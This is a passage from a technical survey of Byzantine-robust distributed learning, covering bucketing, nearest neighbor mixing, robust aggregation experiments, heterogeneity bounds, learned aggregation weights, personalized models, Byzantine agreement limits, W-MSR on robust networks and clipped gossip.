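Bucketing also raises the Byzantine share, because one false update corrupts the average of its whole group. In the worst case, each Byzantine participant lands in a different group, and the share grows by a factor of about $s$. The share of corrupt groups must stay below half, so $s$ can be at most about $n/(2f)$. With seven participants and $f = 2$, this limit is 1.75, so each group has only one member and bucketing has no effect. Twelve hospitals with $f = 2$ could use pairs, and at most two of the six pairs would be corrupt.

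### Averaging each update with its neighbours

Nearest neighbor mixing, which Allouah and colleagues introduced, uses no randomness. The server replaces every update $x_i$ with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including $x_i$ itself, and then applies a robust rule to the $n$ mixed updates. Finding the neighbours takes about $n^2 d$ operations, as in Krum.

In the seven-number example, the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the Byzantine values are 5 and 6. Mixing replaces each value with the average of its five nearest neighbours, counting itself. For every honest value, these neighbours are the five honest values, so each honest value becomes 1.04. The values 5 and 6 both become 2.86, the average of 5, 6, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum, applied to the mixed list, all return 1.04, which is the honest average.

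Mixing does less well if the Byzantine participants both send 0.9. The three values of 0.9 each become 0.94, and 1.1 and 1.2 become 1.04. Each 1.0 has four equally distant neighbours for the last three places in its average. If the three 0.9s fill those places, both 1.0s become 0.94, and all three rules return 0.94. Without mixing, Krum returned 0.90, the median 1.00 and the trimmed mean 0.97, so mixing improves Krum's result but worsens the other two. Mixing pulls updates towards the largest cluster, which here is the three 0.9s, two of them from Byzantine participants.

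Allouah and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that holds in every round. The $n-f$ neighbours of an honest update and the $n-f$ honest updates are sets of equal size, and each contains at most $f$ members that the other lacks. The two averages can therefore differ only because of those members. A false update also enters the neighbourhood only if it is at least as close as some honest update that it displaces. From these facts it follows that the mixed honest updates have an average squared distance from the honest average of at most

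$$\frac{8f}{n-f}$$

times the original spread. This covers both the spread that remains and any shift in the centre. Applying a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ to the mixed updates then gives a combined coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

If $\kappa$ is constant, $\kappa'$ is of order $f/n$. With 1,001 participants and one Byzantine, the median's proven coefficient falls from 4.0 to 0.04.

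The formula guarantees much less for small systems. The median's bound improves only if less than about 9 percent of the participants are Byzantine, and the trimmed mean's never improves, because it is already of order $f/n$ with a smaller constant. When the Byzantine share is larger, the case for mixing therefore rests on experiments.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Allouah and colleagues trained a small image network on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. They split the images so unevenly that many workers held mostly one or two digits. Each worker used batches of 25 images and momentum with $\beta = 0.9$ for 800 rounds. The experiments covered five attacks, each repeated with five random seeds. Two adjusted their strength every round to push the aggregation rule's output as far as possible from the honest average. In another, the Byzantine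 workers copied one honest worker's update, which gives that worker's data extra weight and is almost harmless when all workers have similar data.

Plain averaging with no Byzantine workers reached 98.0 percent accuracy. The table gives each method's accuracy under whichever attack hurt it most.

| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
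| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Random guessing gives about 10 percent accuracy. The reported accuracies are the highest reached at any point in the run, so the final models may have been worse. Mixing was not best in every test. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92.0 percent without mixing and 81.3 percent with it, but under a different attack it fell to 57.9 percent without mixing.

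With mixing, the trimmed mean improved from 27.5 to 79.0 percent. The theory does not predict this gain, because mixing raises the proven coefficient for this system from 3.9 to 11.9. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gain, which their worst-case analysis does not.

Bucketing's poor results are easier to explain, because grouping workers can raise the Byzantine share from 24 to 44 percent. With $f = 4$, the 17 workers are split into nine groups of at most two, and up to four of those groups may be corrupt. The trimmed mean then keeps only the middle of the nine values, so its result after bucketing is identical to the median's.

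On CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, two of the 17 workers were Byzantine and training ran for 2,000 rounds. Bucketing used groups of four, so up to two of the five groups could be corrupt. Under the attack that hides within the spread of honest updates, the median with bucketing stayed near 10 percent accuracy, even when the workers' data was fairly similar. The geometric median with bucketing ended near 10 percent with moderately different data and barely reached 30 percent with similar data. All the rules did far better with mixing. Against workers that trained on false labels, both mixing and bucketing reached good accuracy, though bucketing took longer. Allouah and colleagues always used the largest group size that bucketing's guarantee allows, and smaller groups would have raised the Byzantine share less.

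### When honest losses also differ in steepness

The bound $4\kappa G^2$ assumes $B = 0$. Ruan and colleagues allow the honest gradients' spread to be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\|^2$. They prove that data difference then leaves a final squared gradient of order

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

with or without momentum, and that no better bound holds for all rules with coefficient $\kappa$. Without momentum, noise adds a permanent error of its own.

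A short calculation shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the rule's error is as large as $\kappa$ permits and always points the same way. Training stops where the honest gradient exactly cancels the error. If $g$ is the length of the gradient at that point, then

$$g^2 = \kappa\,(G^2 + B^2 g^2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g^2 = \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

A larger gradient makes the honest updates disagree more, which increases the error. With $\kappa = 0.2$, the squared gradient ends at $0.2\,G^2$ if $B = 0$ and at $G^2$ if $B^2 = 4$. At $B^2 = 5$ there is no limit on it. Ruan and colleagues built such a rule for a one-parameter problem with only honest workers, and the final error grew with $B^2$ as the formula predicts.

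No rule can have a coefficient $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$. Substituting this value into the condition $\kappa B^2 < 1$ gives $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$, which matches the breakdown point that *Robust Distributed Learning* established for any algorithm.

Known rules may fall well short of that limit. The twelve hospitals, with $f = 2$ and $B^2 = 1$, are well below their breakdown point of one third. A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, 0.25, would give them an error of about $G^2/3$. But the trimmed mean's proven coefficient is 1.9, so $\kappa B^2$ may exceed 1, and the theorem then gives no guarantee. At $B^2 = 0.5$ the theorem does give a bound, but it is $30\,G^2$. Sharper bounds on $\kappa$ would help these hospitals more than another rule with a coefficient of the same order.

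### Learning how much each participant should count

Most robust rules give equal weight to every update they keep. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that this is a poor choice when data differs, because removing some participants can leave certain labels underrepresented among the rest. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weights as something to learn along with the model:

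$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1,\quad 0 \le w_i \le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ weights nonzero}.$$

With $s = n-f$ and $t = 1/(n-f)$, this amounts to dropping $f$ participants and averaging the rest equally. A larger $t$ lets the weights vary.

Each step takes two exchanges with the participants. The server first collects gradients and uses the current weights to compute a trial model. It then sends out the trial model, and the participants return their losses and gradients at that model. A participant's weight rises if its first gradient agrees with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and falls in proportion to the loss it reports. The server keeps the $s$ largest weights and adjusts them to meet the constraints.

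Parsa and colleagues tested the method with 200 participants, of whom 10 to 40 percent were malicious. On CIFAR-10, with 40 percent sending updates based on false labels, it reached 70.5 percent accuracy, against 62.2 percent for the next best method, Bulyan. When 40 percent reversed their gradients and participants' data differed more, the figures were 59.4 and 56.2 percent. Bulyan's guarantee requires $n \ge 4f+3$, so it does not cover 80 malicious participants out of 200. The comparison did not include nearest neighbor mixing.

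The theory is weaker than the results. It assumes that no Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one, which clipping can roughly enforce, and its bound on the squared error grows with the number of Byzantine participants rather than their share. The method's fairness to unusual participants is also doubtful, although Parsa and colleagues list fairness among its benefits. It chooses the weights that minimise a weighted loss, which favours participants whose loss is already low. If two hospitals send the same gradients, the one with the harder cases gets less weight. The weights also settled within about 20 rounds, and later adjustments had little effect, so a participant that behaves well at first and then turns malicious might keep much of its influence.

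### Sharing only part of the model

Another way to handle differences in data is to stop requiring all participants to use the same model. In the example with groups at $-1$ and $+1$, all the error came from the groups needing different values of a single shared parameter. Letting each participant keep its own copy of that parameter would remove this source of error.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* applies this idea to neural networks. All participants share the representation, the large part of the network that turns an input into features. Each has its own head, the final layer that turns features into predictions. In every round, a participant fits its head to its own data, computes a gradient for the representation on a separate batch, and sends the server only the momentum of that gradient. The server applies a robust rule to these momentums and never receives the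 heads.

This removes the lasting error if one representation, combined with a suitable head for each participant, can describe everyone's data up to random noise. At that representation, every honest participant's loss is as low as it can be, so the honest gradients are all zero apart from the effects of noise and limited data. Any other disagreement arises because the representation is not yet right. The paper's error bound therefore has no term like $\kappa G^2$, and its terms shrink with more rounds or more data per participant. The proof also requires that training starts close enough to the right representation, that participants fit their heads exactly, and that $\kappa$ is below a threshold.

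In all the experiments, the server used nearest neighbor mixing followed by Krum or the trimmed mean. The two image-classification tests had 50 honest and five Byzantine participants in each round. On CIFAR-10, separate heads raised accuracy by 38 to 42 percentage points over one common model, for example from 46.4 to 88.5 percent. Much of this gain comes from an easier task. Each participant had images from only two of the ten classes and was tested on the same kind of data, so a personal head had only two classes to tell apart. On handwritten characters sorted by writer, the gain was 19 to 22 points. A third test, with 20 honest and five Byzantine participants per round, predicted exam scores at 139 schools. Separate heads lowered the squared error from about 0.76 to 0.63 under one attack and from 0.65 to 0.63 under the other.

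### What honest minorities lose

The proof that no rule can bring $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$ also shows that a rule can be forced to ignore an honest minority. If $n-f$ participants send 0, any rule with a finite $\kappa$ must return 0, even when the other $f$ are honest and just have different patients. Suppose there are twelve hospitals, $f = 2$, and only one hospital sees a certain rare fracture. If the others' gradients are zero in the parameters that recognise it, that hospital has no influence on those parameters in any round.

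This does not contradict the guarantees, because their assumptions exclude this case. With one hospital sending $g$ and eleven sending 0, the spread is 11 times the squared mean, so $B^2$ must be at least 11 if $G$ is small. Ruan and colleagues cite a result that even without an attack, the coefficient of a robust rule is at least $f/(n-f)$, here 0.2. The product of $B^2$ and this coefficient is therefore at least 2.2, above the limit of 1.

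The impact statement of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) describes a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness, because filtering outliers may also discard minority perspectives. The average loss over honest participants can mask this problem, just as overall accuracy masked the attack on the digit 1.

Real collaborations may be more exposed than the usual tests suggest. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that those tests mostly divide standard datasets among 20 to 100 artificial participants, whereas hospital collaborations can have only a few members of very unequal size. Weighting each hospital by its number of patients may preserve accuracy, but the breakdown point then depends on the Byzantine hospitals' share of the data rather than their number. If one of the twelve held 55 percent of the X-rays, no weighted rule could protect the others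 from it. The paper also distinguishes the damage done by a large Byzantine hospital's false updates from the loss of its honest data, which no defence could recover. An operator can measure that loss by training once without the hospital.

Personal models partly answer the objection. The hospital with the rare fracture can train its own head on its own images, and the server cannot discard that head. But the hospital's updates to the shared part of the network still pass through the robust rule, so that part may never learn the features that only this hospital needs.

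Weaker assumptions about how the data differ help in other cases. If one large model can fit every honest participant's data, then $G = 0$ and the error vanishes as long as $\kappa B^2 < 1$. A hospital with unusual data then loses nothing in the end, provided the other hospitals' data also push the model towards what that hospital needs. This is plausible for children's X-rays, which have a lot in common with adults', but much less plausible for a fracture that no other hospital sees.

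An operator can also recruit more participants like the unusual one, until there are more than $f$ of them. If three children's hospitals send 1 and nine other hospitals send 0, the honest average is 0.25. The trimmed mean with $f = 2$ returns 0.125, half the honest average, and the median still returns 0. Nearest neighbor mixing raises the median to 0.1, because it replaces each 0 with the average of the ten values nearest to it, including itself, and one of those ten must come from a children's hospital.

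## How connected a network must be for honest nodes to agree

Every rule described so far runs on a server. Without one, the twelve hospitals would need to be able to agree on something before they could train a model together. In the simplest version of this problem, each node starts with one number and the honest nodes must end up with the same value.

### The node that never moves

The usual method is gossip. In each round, node $i$ replaces its value $x_i$ with

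$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_{j \in N_i \cup \{i\}} w_{ij}\, x_j^t ,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours and the weights are positive and add up to 1. A node with $d_i$ neighbours can simply give each value the weight $1/(1+d_i)$. If every node follows the rule and a path joins any two nodes, all the values converge to a common one.

When nodes repeatedly average their values with their neighbors', a single node that never changes its value pulls the others toward it. Suppose four nodes are all linked to one another, the three honest ones start at 0, and the fourth always sends 1. After one round of equal-weight averaging, the honest nodes hold 0.25. Each further round closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, so after 20 rounds they hold 0.997.

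The same happens in any connected network. Let $D$ be the largest distance between an honest node's value and the fixed one. Averaging never increases $D$. Every honest node has a path from the stubborn node, so some of the fixed value reaches each of them within $n$ rounds, and $D$ shrinks by at least a constant factor every $n$ rounds. The stubborn node needs no knowledge of the others. A frozen machine that keeps sending its last value does the same damage.

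### The classical limits

Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that honest nodes can reach agreement despite $f$ Byzantine nodes if and only if the network has at least $3f+1$ nodes and a connectivity of at least $2f+1$. Connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the network, and it equals the number of separate paths guaranteed between any two unlinked nodes.

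Three nodes are enough to explain the limit of one third. Suppose A sends a value to B and C, which must end up with the same value, and with A's value if A is honest. B receives 1 from A, but C reports that A sent 0. If A is honest and C is lying, B must settle on 1. If A instead sent 1 to B and 0 to C, B receives the same messages and still settles on 1. By the same reasoning, C settles on 0, so two honest nodes disagree. With more nodes but $n \le 3f$, the same contradiction arises between three groups of at most $f$ nodes each.

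Connectivity matters because nodes without a direct link rely on others to relay their messages. Suppose only two nodes, P and Q, connect the left side of a network to the right. If the left side holds 1 and P is Byzantine, P can report 0 while Q truthfully reports 1, and nodes on the right cannot tell which report is true. With three separate paths, one Byzantine node can corrupt only one copy of the message, so the majority is correct. With at most $f$ Byzantine nodes, $2f+1$ separate paths deliver at least $f+1$ true copies.

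Both limits depend on assumptions about messages. Lamport and colleagues derived the one-third limit for "oral" messages, which a relaying node can alter without detection. If nodes use unforgeable signatures, C can no longer invent a message from A, and the honest nodes can agree on what any one node sent however many nodes are Byzantine, as long as the honest nodes can reach each other through honest nodes. Signatures don't prove that a value is right, so the ceiling of one half still applies when nodes combine everyone's values.

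*Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) extended the limits to approximate agreement, in which honest nodes' values only have to end up close together. Its proofs cover deterministic methods without signatures. The positive results also assume that messages arrive on time. If delays have no limit, a single misbehaving node can prevent any deterministic method from guaranteeing exact agreement, which is one reason researchers often settle for values that keep getting closer together.

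*Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981) had already shown that the two limits are the same whether or not the nodes know the network's layout. But methods that reach these limits relay messages across the whole network, which requires sending a lot of data when each message is a model update.

### Dropping the most extreme neighbours

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a much cheaper rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), in which a node uses only what its direct neighbours send. It takes a number $F$, the most misbehaving neighbours any honest node may have. In every round, each node does the following:

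1. It collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
2. It drops the $F$ largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
4. It averages what remains, including its own value.

With $F = 1$, a node that holds 5 and receives 1, 4, 6 and 100 drops 1 and 100 and stays at 5, the average of 4, 5 and 6. A node that holds 10 and receives 2, 4 and 7 drops only the 2 and moves to 7, the average of 4, 7 and 10. A trimmed mean of 2, 4, 7 and 10 would also drop the node's own 10, the one value it knows to be honest.

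Under W-MSR, an honest node's value never leaves the range of the honest values. A node keeps a false value above that range only if it has dropped $F$ others at least as large. Those would also have to be false, so the node would have at least $F+1$ misbehaving neighbours, more than the $F$ that W-MSR assumes. This holds in any network, so poor connectivity can prevent agreement but cannot push an honest node out of the range.

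High connectivity does not guarantee agreement under W-MSR, though. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two equal groups in which every node is linked to all the others in its group and to exactly one node in the other group. With 100 nodes, the connectivity is 50, enough for the classical methods to withstand 24 Byzantine nodes. But if one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and every node runs W-MSR with $F = 1$, each node discards the value of its one disagreeing neighbour and keeps its own. The two groups therefore never agree, even though no node misbehaves.

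Connectivity counts separate paths, including paths through intermediate nodes, but under W-MSR a node never learns that 49 other members of its group have also received values from the other group. It receives only one differing value, which could be false. Adding links between the groups does not help if $F$ rises with them. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in two groups of four, where every node has two links to the other group and the connectivity is 5. With $F = 2$, the groups again never agree. Real networks can have this shape, for example when two companies each link all their own machines together but connect few of them to the other company's.

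### Robust networks

To avoid such a stalemate, some single node must have enough neighbours outside its own group. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no node in common, at least one group contains a node with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. The groups need not cover the whole network. The 100-node example is only 1-robust.

LeBlanc and colleagues also define a finer property. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if, for any two such groups, either every node in one of them has at least $r$ neighbours outside its group, or at least $s$ nodes across the two groups do. With $s = 1$, this is $r$-robustness.

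How robust the network must be depends on what the misbehaving nodes can do. In this literature, a "malicious" node may send any value but, unlike a Byzantine one, must send the same value to all its neighbours. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control*, attribute the difference to the communication medium, since a radio broadcast reaches every neighbour in the same form, while separate connections let a node send conflicting messages. Volunteers who train over the internet usually have separate connections. If they post their updates to shared storage, as in the Covenant run, this is closer to a broadcast, provided the storage gives everyone the same file.

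| Misbehaving nodes | How many | Condition for agreement under W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | $F$ in the whole network | exactly when the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust |
| Malicious | $F$ among any honest node's neighbours | $(2F+1)$-robust is enough, $2F$-robust is not always |
| Byzantine | $F$ by either count | exactly when the links among honest nodes form an $(F+1)$-robust network, which a $(2F+1)$-robust network guarantees |

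Suppose a network is not $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. Then it contains two groups that together have at most $F$ nodes with more than $F$ neighbours outside their own group, and each group also has at least one node with $F$ or fewer. Let one group start at 0, the other at 1, and all other nodes in between. If the well-connected nodes in the two groups are malicious, they can keep their values fixed. Each honest node in these groups has at most $F$ outside neighbours, so it discards all their values and keeps its own, and the two groups never agree.

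The proof of the opposite direction assumes, for contradiction, that the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust but the highest and lowest honest values settle at different limits. It puts the nodes near or above the upper limit in one group and those near or below the lower limit in another. Because the network is robust and has at most $F$ malicious nodes, some honest node in one of the groups has at least $F+1$ neighbours outside its group. If that node is in the upper group, these neighbours all hold lower values. The node can drop only $F$ of them, so it averages in at least one and moves down out of the group. The proof narrows the groups slightly each round so that no honest node enters. Eventually one group has no honest members left, so either the highest honest value has fallen below its supposed limit or the lowest has risen above its own.

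Byzantine nodes can do more harm because they can send each group the value it already holds. An honest node then needs $F+1$ *honest* neighbours outside its group. Since up to $F$ of its outside neighbours may be Byzantine, it needs $2F+1$ of them in total.

Three fully linked nodes show why it matters whether a misbehaving node can send different values to different neighbours. A holds 0, B holds 1, the third node misbehaves, and $F = 1$. If the third node must send A and B the same value, say 1, A receives two 1s, drops one and moves to 0.5, while B stays at 1. The difference between A and B then halves every round. If the third node can send 0 to A and 1 to B, A drops B's value, B drops A's, and neither moves. This matches the classical rule that tolerating one Byzantine node takes at least four nodes.

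### Checking a small network by hand

Suppose a network has five nodes, A to E, and every possible link except the one between D and E. To withstand one Byzantine node, it should be 3-robust. Checking this involves 90 pairs of groups, but a short argument covers them all because at least one group in each pair has at most two nodes.

If the smaller group is a single node, it has at least three neighbours, all outside the group. If it is a pair that includes A, B or C, that node has four neighbours, and at most one is in the pair, so at least three are outside. The only other pair is D and E, which are not linked to each other, so D's three neighbours are all outside. The network is therefore 3-robust.

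Removing the link between A and B as well leaves eight of the ten possible links, but the network is no longer 3-robust. When the nodes are split into {A, D} and {B, C, E}, no node has three neighbours outside its own group. A has two (C and E), D has two (B and C), C has two (A and D), and B and E have one each.

### What the honest nodes agree on

The common value lies within the range of the honest nodes' starting values, but it need not be their average. Suppose five honest, fully linked nodes hold 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with $F = 1$. The four nodes at 0 each drop the 1 and stay at 0. The fifth drops one of the zeros, moves to 0.25, and keeps falling towards 0. The group agrees on 0, although the average is 0.2. The fifth node is honest but has no influence on the result, like the hospital that alone sees a rare fracture.

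A misbehaving node can also shift the result within the range of the honest nodes' starting values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a (2,2)-robust network of 14 nodes in which the node with the most links was malicious and the honest nodes' starting values ranged from 0 to 1. Under plain averaging, the malicious node drove the others outside that range and prevented agreement. Under W-MSR, the honest nodes agreed on a value within the range. They still did so, but more slowly, when about half of the links failed in nine rounds out of ten. LeBlanc and colleagues remark, however, that the malicious node could steer the group to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it.

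A malicious node has less power in a denser network. Suppose five nodes are fully linked and the four honest ones hold 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.5. The honest nodes agree on 0.65 if the malicious node always sends 1, and on 0.35 if it always sends 0. After the first round, every honest node drops the malicious node's value because it lies outside the honest range.

How much this matters depends on how far apart the honest nodes start. Suppose each hospital starts with the value of one parameter that best suits its own data, and the losses are convex. The agreed value and the best value for all the honest hospitals together then both lie within the range of the honest hospitals' starting values. If that range is 0.30 to 0.34, the two values differ by at most 0.04. If it is 0 to 1, they could differ by as much as 1, so the guarantee is almost useless.

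### The fewest links that suffice

No network of $n$ nodes can be more than $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, and a fully linked one reaches that level. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, worked out how many of its links are necessary. Write $r$ for $\lceil n/2 \rceil$. For odd $n$, they prove that the network must contain $r+1$ nodes that all have links to one another, and that each of the other $r-2$ nodes adds at least $r$ links. This gives a minimum of

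$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} + r(r-2) = \frac{3r(r-1)}{2} .$$

The formula for even $n$ is similar. The last column of the table gives the minimum for $(r, r)$-robustness, which lets the network withstand $r-1$ malicious nodes.

| Nodes | All possible links | Fewest for $r$-robust | Fewest for $(r, r)$-robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 30 | 435 | 323 | 428 |
| 105 | 5,460 | 4,134 | 5,460 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 33,601 | 44,775 |

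A network needs about three quarters of all possible links to reach maximum $r$-robustness, and nearly all of them to reach maximum $(r, r)$-robustness. These networks have no spare links. Lee and Panagou simulated a network of nine nodes, two of them Byzantine, and the honest nodes reached agreement when the network was 5-robust but failed to after a single link was removed.

The robustness level can also understate how many Byzantine nodes a network can tolerate. In a network of 105 nodes, 53-robustness guarantees agreement despite 26 Byzantine nodes. Linking every pair of nodes raises this number to 34, the classical limit, because the 71 honest nodes then form a 36-robust network among themselves.

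Most systems need much less than the maximum. The twelve hospitals, with two Byzantine members, need a 5-robust network. They could link six hospitals fully to one another and link each of the other six to any five of those, using 45 of the 66 possible links. This network is 5-robust because of Lee and Panagou's construction for nine nodes and a growth rule for adding the rest. LeBlanc and colleagues proved the rule, which is that an $r$-robust network stays $r$-robust when a new node joins with at least $r$ links to it. A thirteenth hospital could therefore join with five links without rechecking the network.

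Building a robust network is much easier than testing an existing one. Twelve nodes have 261,625 pairs of groups, which a computer can check quickly, but a hundred nodes have more than $10^{47}$. Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given network is $r$-robust is coNP-complete for any $r \ge 2$, so there is probably no efficient method. Quick tests can still settle some cases. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) shows that a network of any size with fewer than $3r(r-1)/2$ links cannot be $r$-robust. It also cites a guarantee that a network is $r$-robust if its algebraic connectivity, a measure of how fast gossip spreads information, is high enough.

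An operator can also choose a layout whose robustness is known. Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, arrange the nodes in a ring and let each receive values from the $k$ nodes before it. This network is $\lceil k/2 \rceil$-robust whatever the number of nodes, and every node carries the same load. With $k = 9$, it withstands two Byzantine nodes.

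Random links usually work too. Zhang and colleagues showed that if each possible link exists independently with the same probability, a large network becomes $r$-robust at essentially the same density at which its connectivity reaches $r$. For 1,000 nodes and $r = 5$, the formula for this density gives about 15 neighbours per node, although the result is proved only in the limit of very large networks. The wide gap between connectivity and robustness in the two-group example therefore comes from its special structure. However, an operator cannot count on random links if participants choose their own neighbours, because an attacker can choose too.

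### Relaying values over several hops

Nodes can partly make up for having few links by relaying their neighbours' values. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) extends W-MSR to messages that travel up to $l$ links, or hops, and carry a record of their route. A malicious node can falsify the messages it relays as well as its own value, so dropping $F$ values at each end is not enough. Instead, at each end, a node drops the largest set of extreme messages that $F$ nodes could together have sent or altered.

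A ring of four nodes shows the benefit of relaying messages over two hops. The nodes are numbered 1 to 4 around the ring, nodes 1 and 2 hold 0, nodes 3 and 4 hold 1, and $F = 1$. With direct messages only, each node has one neighbour that disagrees with it, drops that neighbour's value, and never changes its own. With two hops, node 1 receives a 1 from node 4 and also receives node 3's value by two routes, through nodes 2 and 4. No single node could have faked all three messages, so node 1 drops two of them, keeps the third, and changes its value to $1/3$. By symmetry, node 2 also changes to $1/3$, and nodes 3 and 4 change to $2/3$. The gap shrinks to a third of its size in every round.

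Yuan and Ishii proved that honest nodes agree despite up to $F$ malicious nodes exactly when the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust with $l$ hops. This version of robustness counts the separate routes of up to $l$ hops that reach a node from outside its group without passing through a malicious node. The condition must hold wherever the malicious nodes are.

The ring meets the condition for $F = 1$. A node on its own, or grouped with the node opposite, has both neighbours outside its group. The only other splits are into two pairs of neighbours. At least one pair contains no malicious node, and each of its members receives one outside value directly and another through its partner.

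The ring's connectivity is 2, which is too low to meet the classical condition for one Byzantine node. The method works there on the assumption that a malicious node must send the same message to both neighbours. Over separate internet connections, that assumption would need support, such as signed messages that neighbours compare.

Relaying also requires each node to know the layout of the network up to $l$ hops away and to identify which neighbour delivered each message. If every node has five neighbours, two hops mean up to 25 messages per round for each node instead of five, which is a heavy load when every message is a copy of a large model. Extra hops also cannot fully replace direct links. In an example from Yuan and Ishii, a network in which each node has four neighbours withstands one malicious node without relaying and two with two hops, but no number of hops would let it withstand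 three.

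## Training without a central server

In each round of training without a server, node $i$ moves its copy of the model, $\theta_i$, a step along its own momentum $m_i$, sends the result to its neighbours, and mixes what it receives with its own copy:

$$\theta_i^{t+1/2} = \theta_i^t - \gamma\, m_i^t, \qquad \theta_i^{t+1} = \text{Mix}\big(\theta_i^{t+1/2};\ \theta_j^{t+1/2} \text{ for each neighbour } j\big).$$

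With plain gossip averaging, a single Byzantine node can move every honest model to an arbitrary point. A robust replacement has to reduce the differences between honest models after gradient steps on different data, while keeping their average close to what those steps produced.

*Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) measures separately how much a mixing step reduces disagreement among the honest models and how far it moves their average. Let the disagreement $V$ be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their average. A mixing step is an $(\alpha, \lambda)$-reduction if the disagreement afterwards is at most $\alpha V$ and the squared distance the average moves is at most $\lambda V$. The paper proves that training converges for any $\alpha < 1$ and finite $\lambda$, with a permanent error of order $\frac{\lambda}{(1-\alpha)^2}(G^2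 + \sigma^2)$. As with a server, worker momentum can remove the $\sigma^2$ part, which is due to noise.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) proved in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* that robust training is equivalent to a robust agreement task they call averaging agreement. In this task, the honest nodes must bring their vectors as close together as required, while the average of those vectors may move by at most a fixed multiple of the largest starting distance between them. Any method that solves one problem can be used to solve the other, so a limit on one also applies to the other.

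They give two solutions for networks in which every node can reach every other and messages may take arbitrarily long. One averages the tightest group of vectors and needs $n \ge 6f+1$. The other combines reliable broadcast with the trimmed mean and needs only $n \ge 3f+1$, the fewest possible, but its average can move further. With two Byzantine members, the twelve hospitals could use only the second, since the first needs thirteen. Computation is a drawback of the 2020 method. In the comparison by Farhadkhani and colleagues, it needs 32 times as many gradients to halve the target for the squared gradient, while ordinary SGD needs four times as many.

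### Why nodes should combine differences

Each node can apply a robust rule to its neighbours' models and adopt the result. When the network is sparse and the nodes hold different data, this gives a biased model even if no node is Byzantine.

Suppose three honest nodes form a chain A–B–C and hold the values 0, 1 and 0, whose average is $1/3$. If each node repeatedly replaces its value with the mean of its neighbourhood, including itself, they converge to $3/7$. B counts for more because it belongs to all three neighbourhoods, while A and C belong to two each. A robust rule that estimated every neighbourhood's mean perfectly would give the same result. In training, B's data would get three sevenths of the weight in the loss.

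Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, therefore have each node combine the differences between its own model and its neighbours'. Without any protection, the update is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \sum_{j \in N_i} (\theta_i - \theta_j),$$

where $\eta$ is a gossip step size. Whatever A gains from B, B loses to A, so the sum of all the models never changes. With $\eta = 1/3$, the three nodes in the chain all hold $1/3$ after one step. A robust version has to protect this sum of differences, and its error shrinks as the nodes come to agree.

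### Clipping the pull of each neighbour

ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, already worked this way. It adapts centered clipping, with each node's own model as the centre:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} w_{ij}\big(\theta_i + \text{clip}(\theta_j - \theta_i,\ \tau_i)\big),$$

where the clip function shortens any vector longer than $\tau_i$ to that length. The weights at each node add up to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. Nodes can choose the weights without a coordinator by telling their neighbours how many links they have, $d_i$, and setting $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\max(d_i, d_j))$. A Byzantine node that lies about its number of links can get a weight of at most $1/(1+d_i)$ at node $i$.

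He et al. point out that the harm Byzantine nodes can do depends mainly on $b_i$, the total weight that honest node $i$ gives to its Byzantine neighbours, and little on the Byzantine share of all nodes. One Byzantine node linked to every other node can do more harm than many with few links.

Their proof needs a particular threshold:

$$\tau_i^2 = \frac{1}{b_i} \sum_{j \text{ honest}} w_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}\|\theta_i - \theta_j\|^2 .$$

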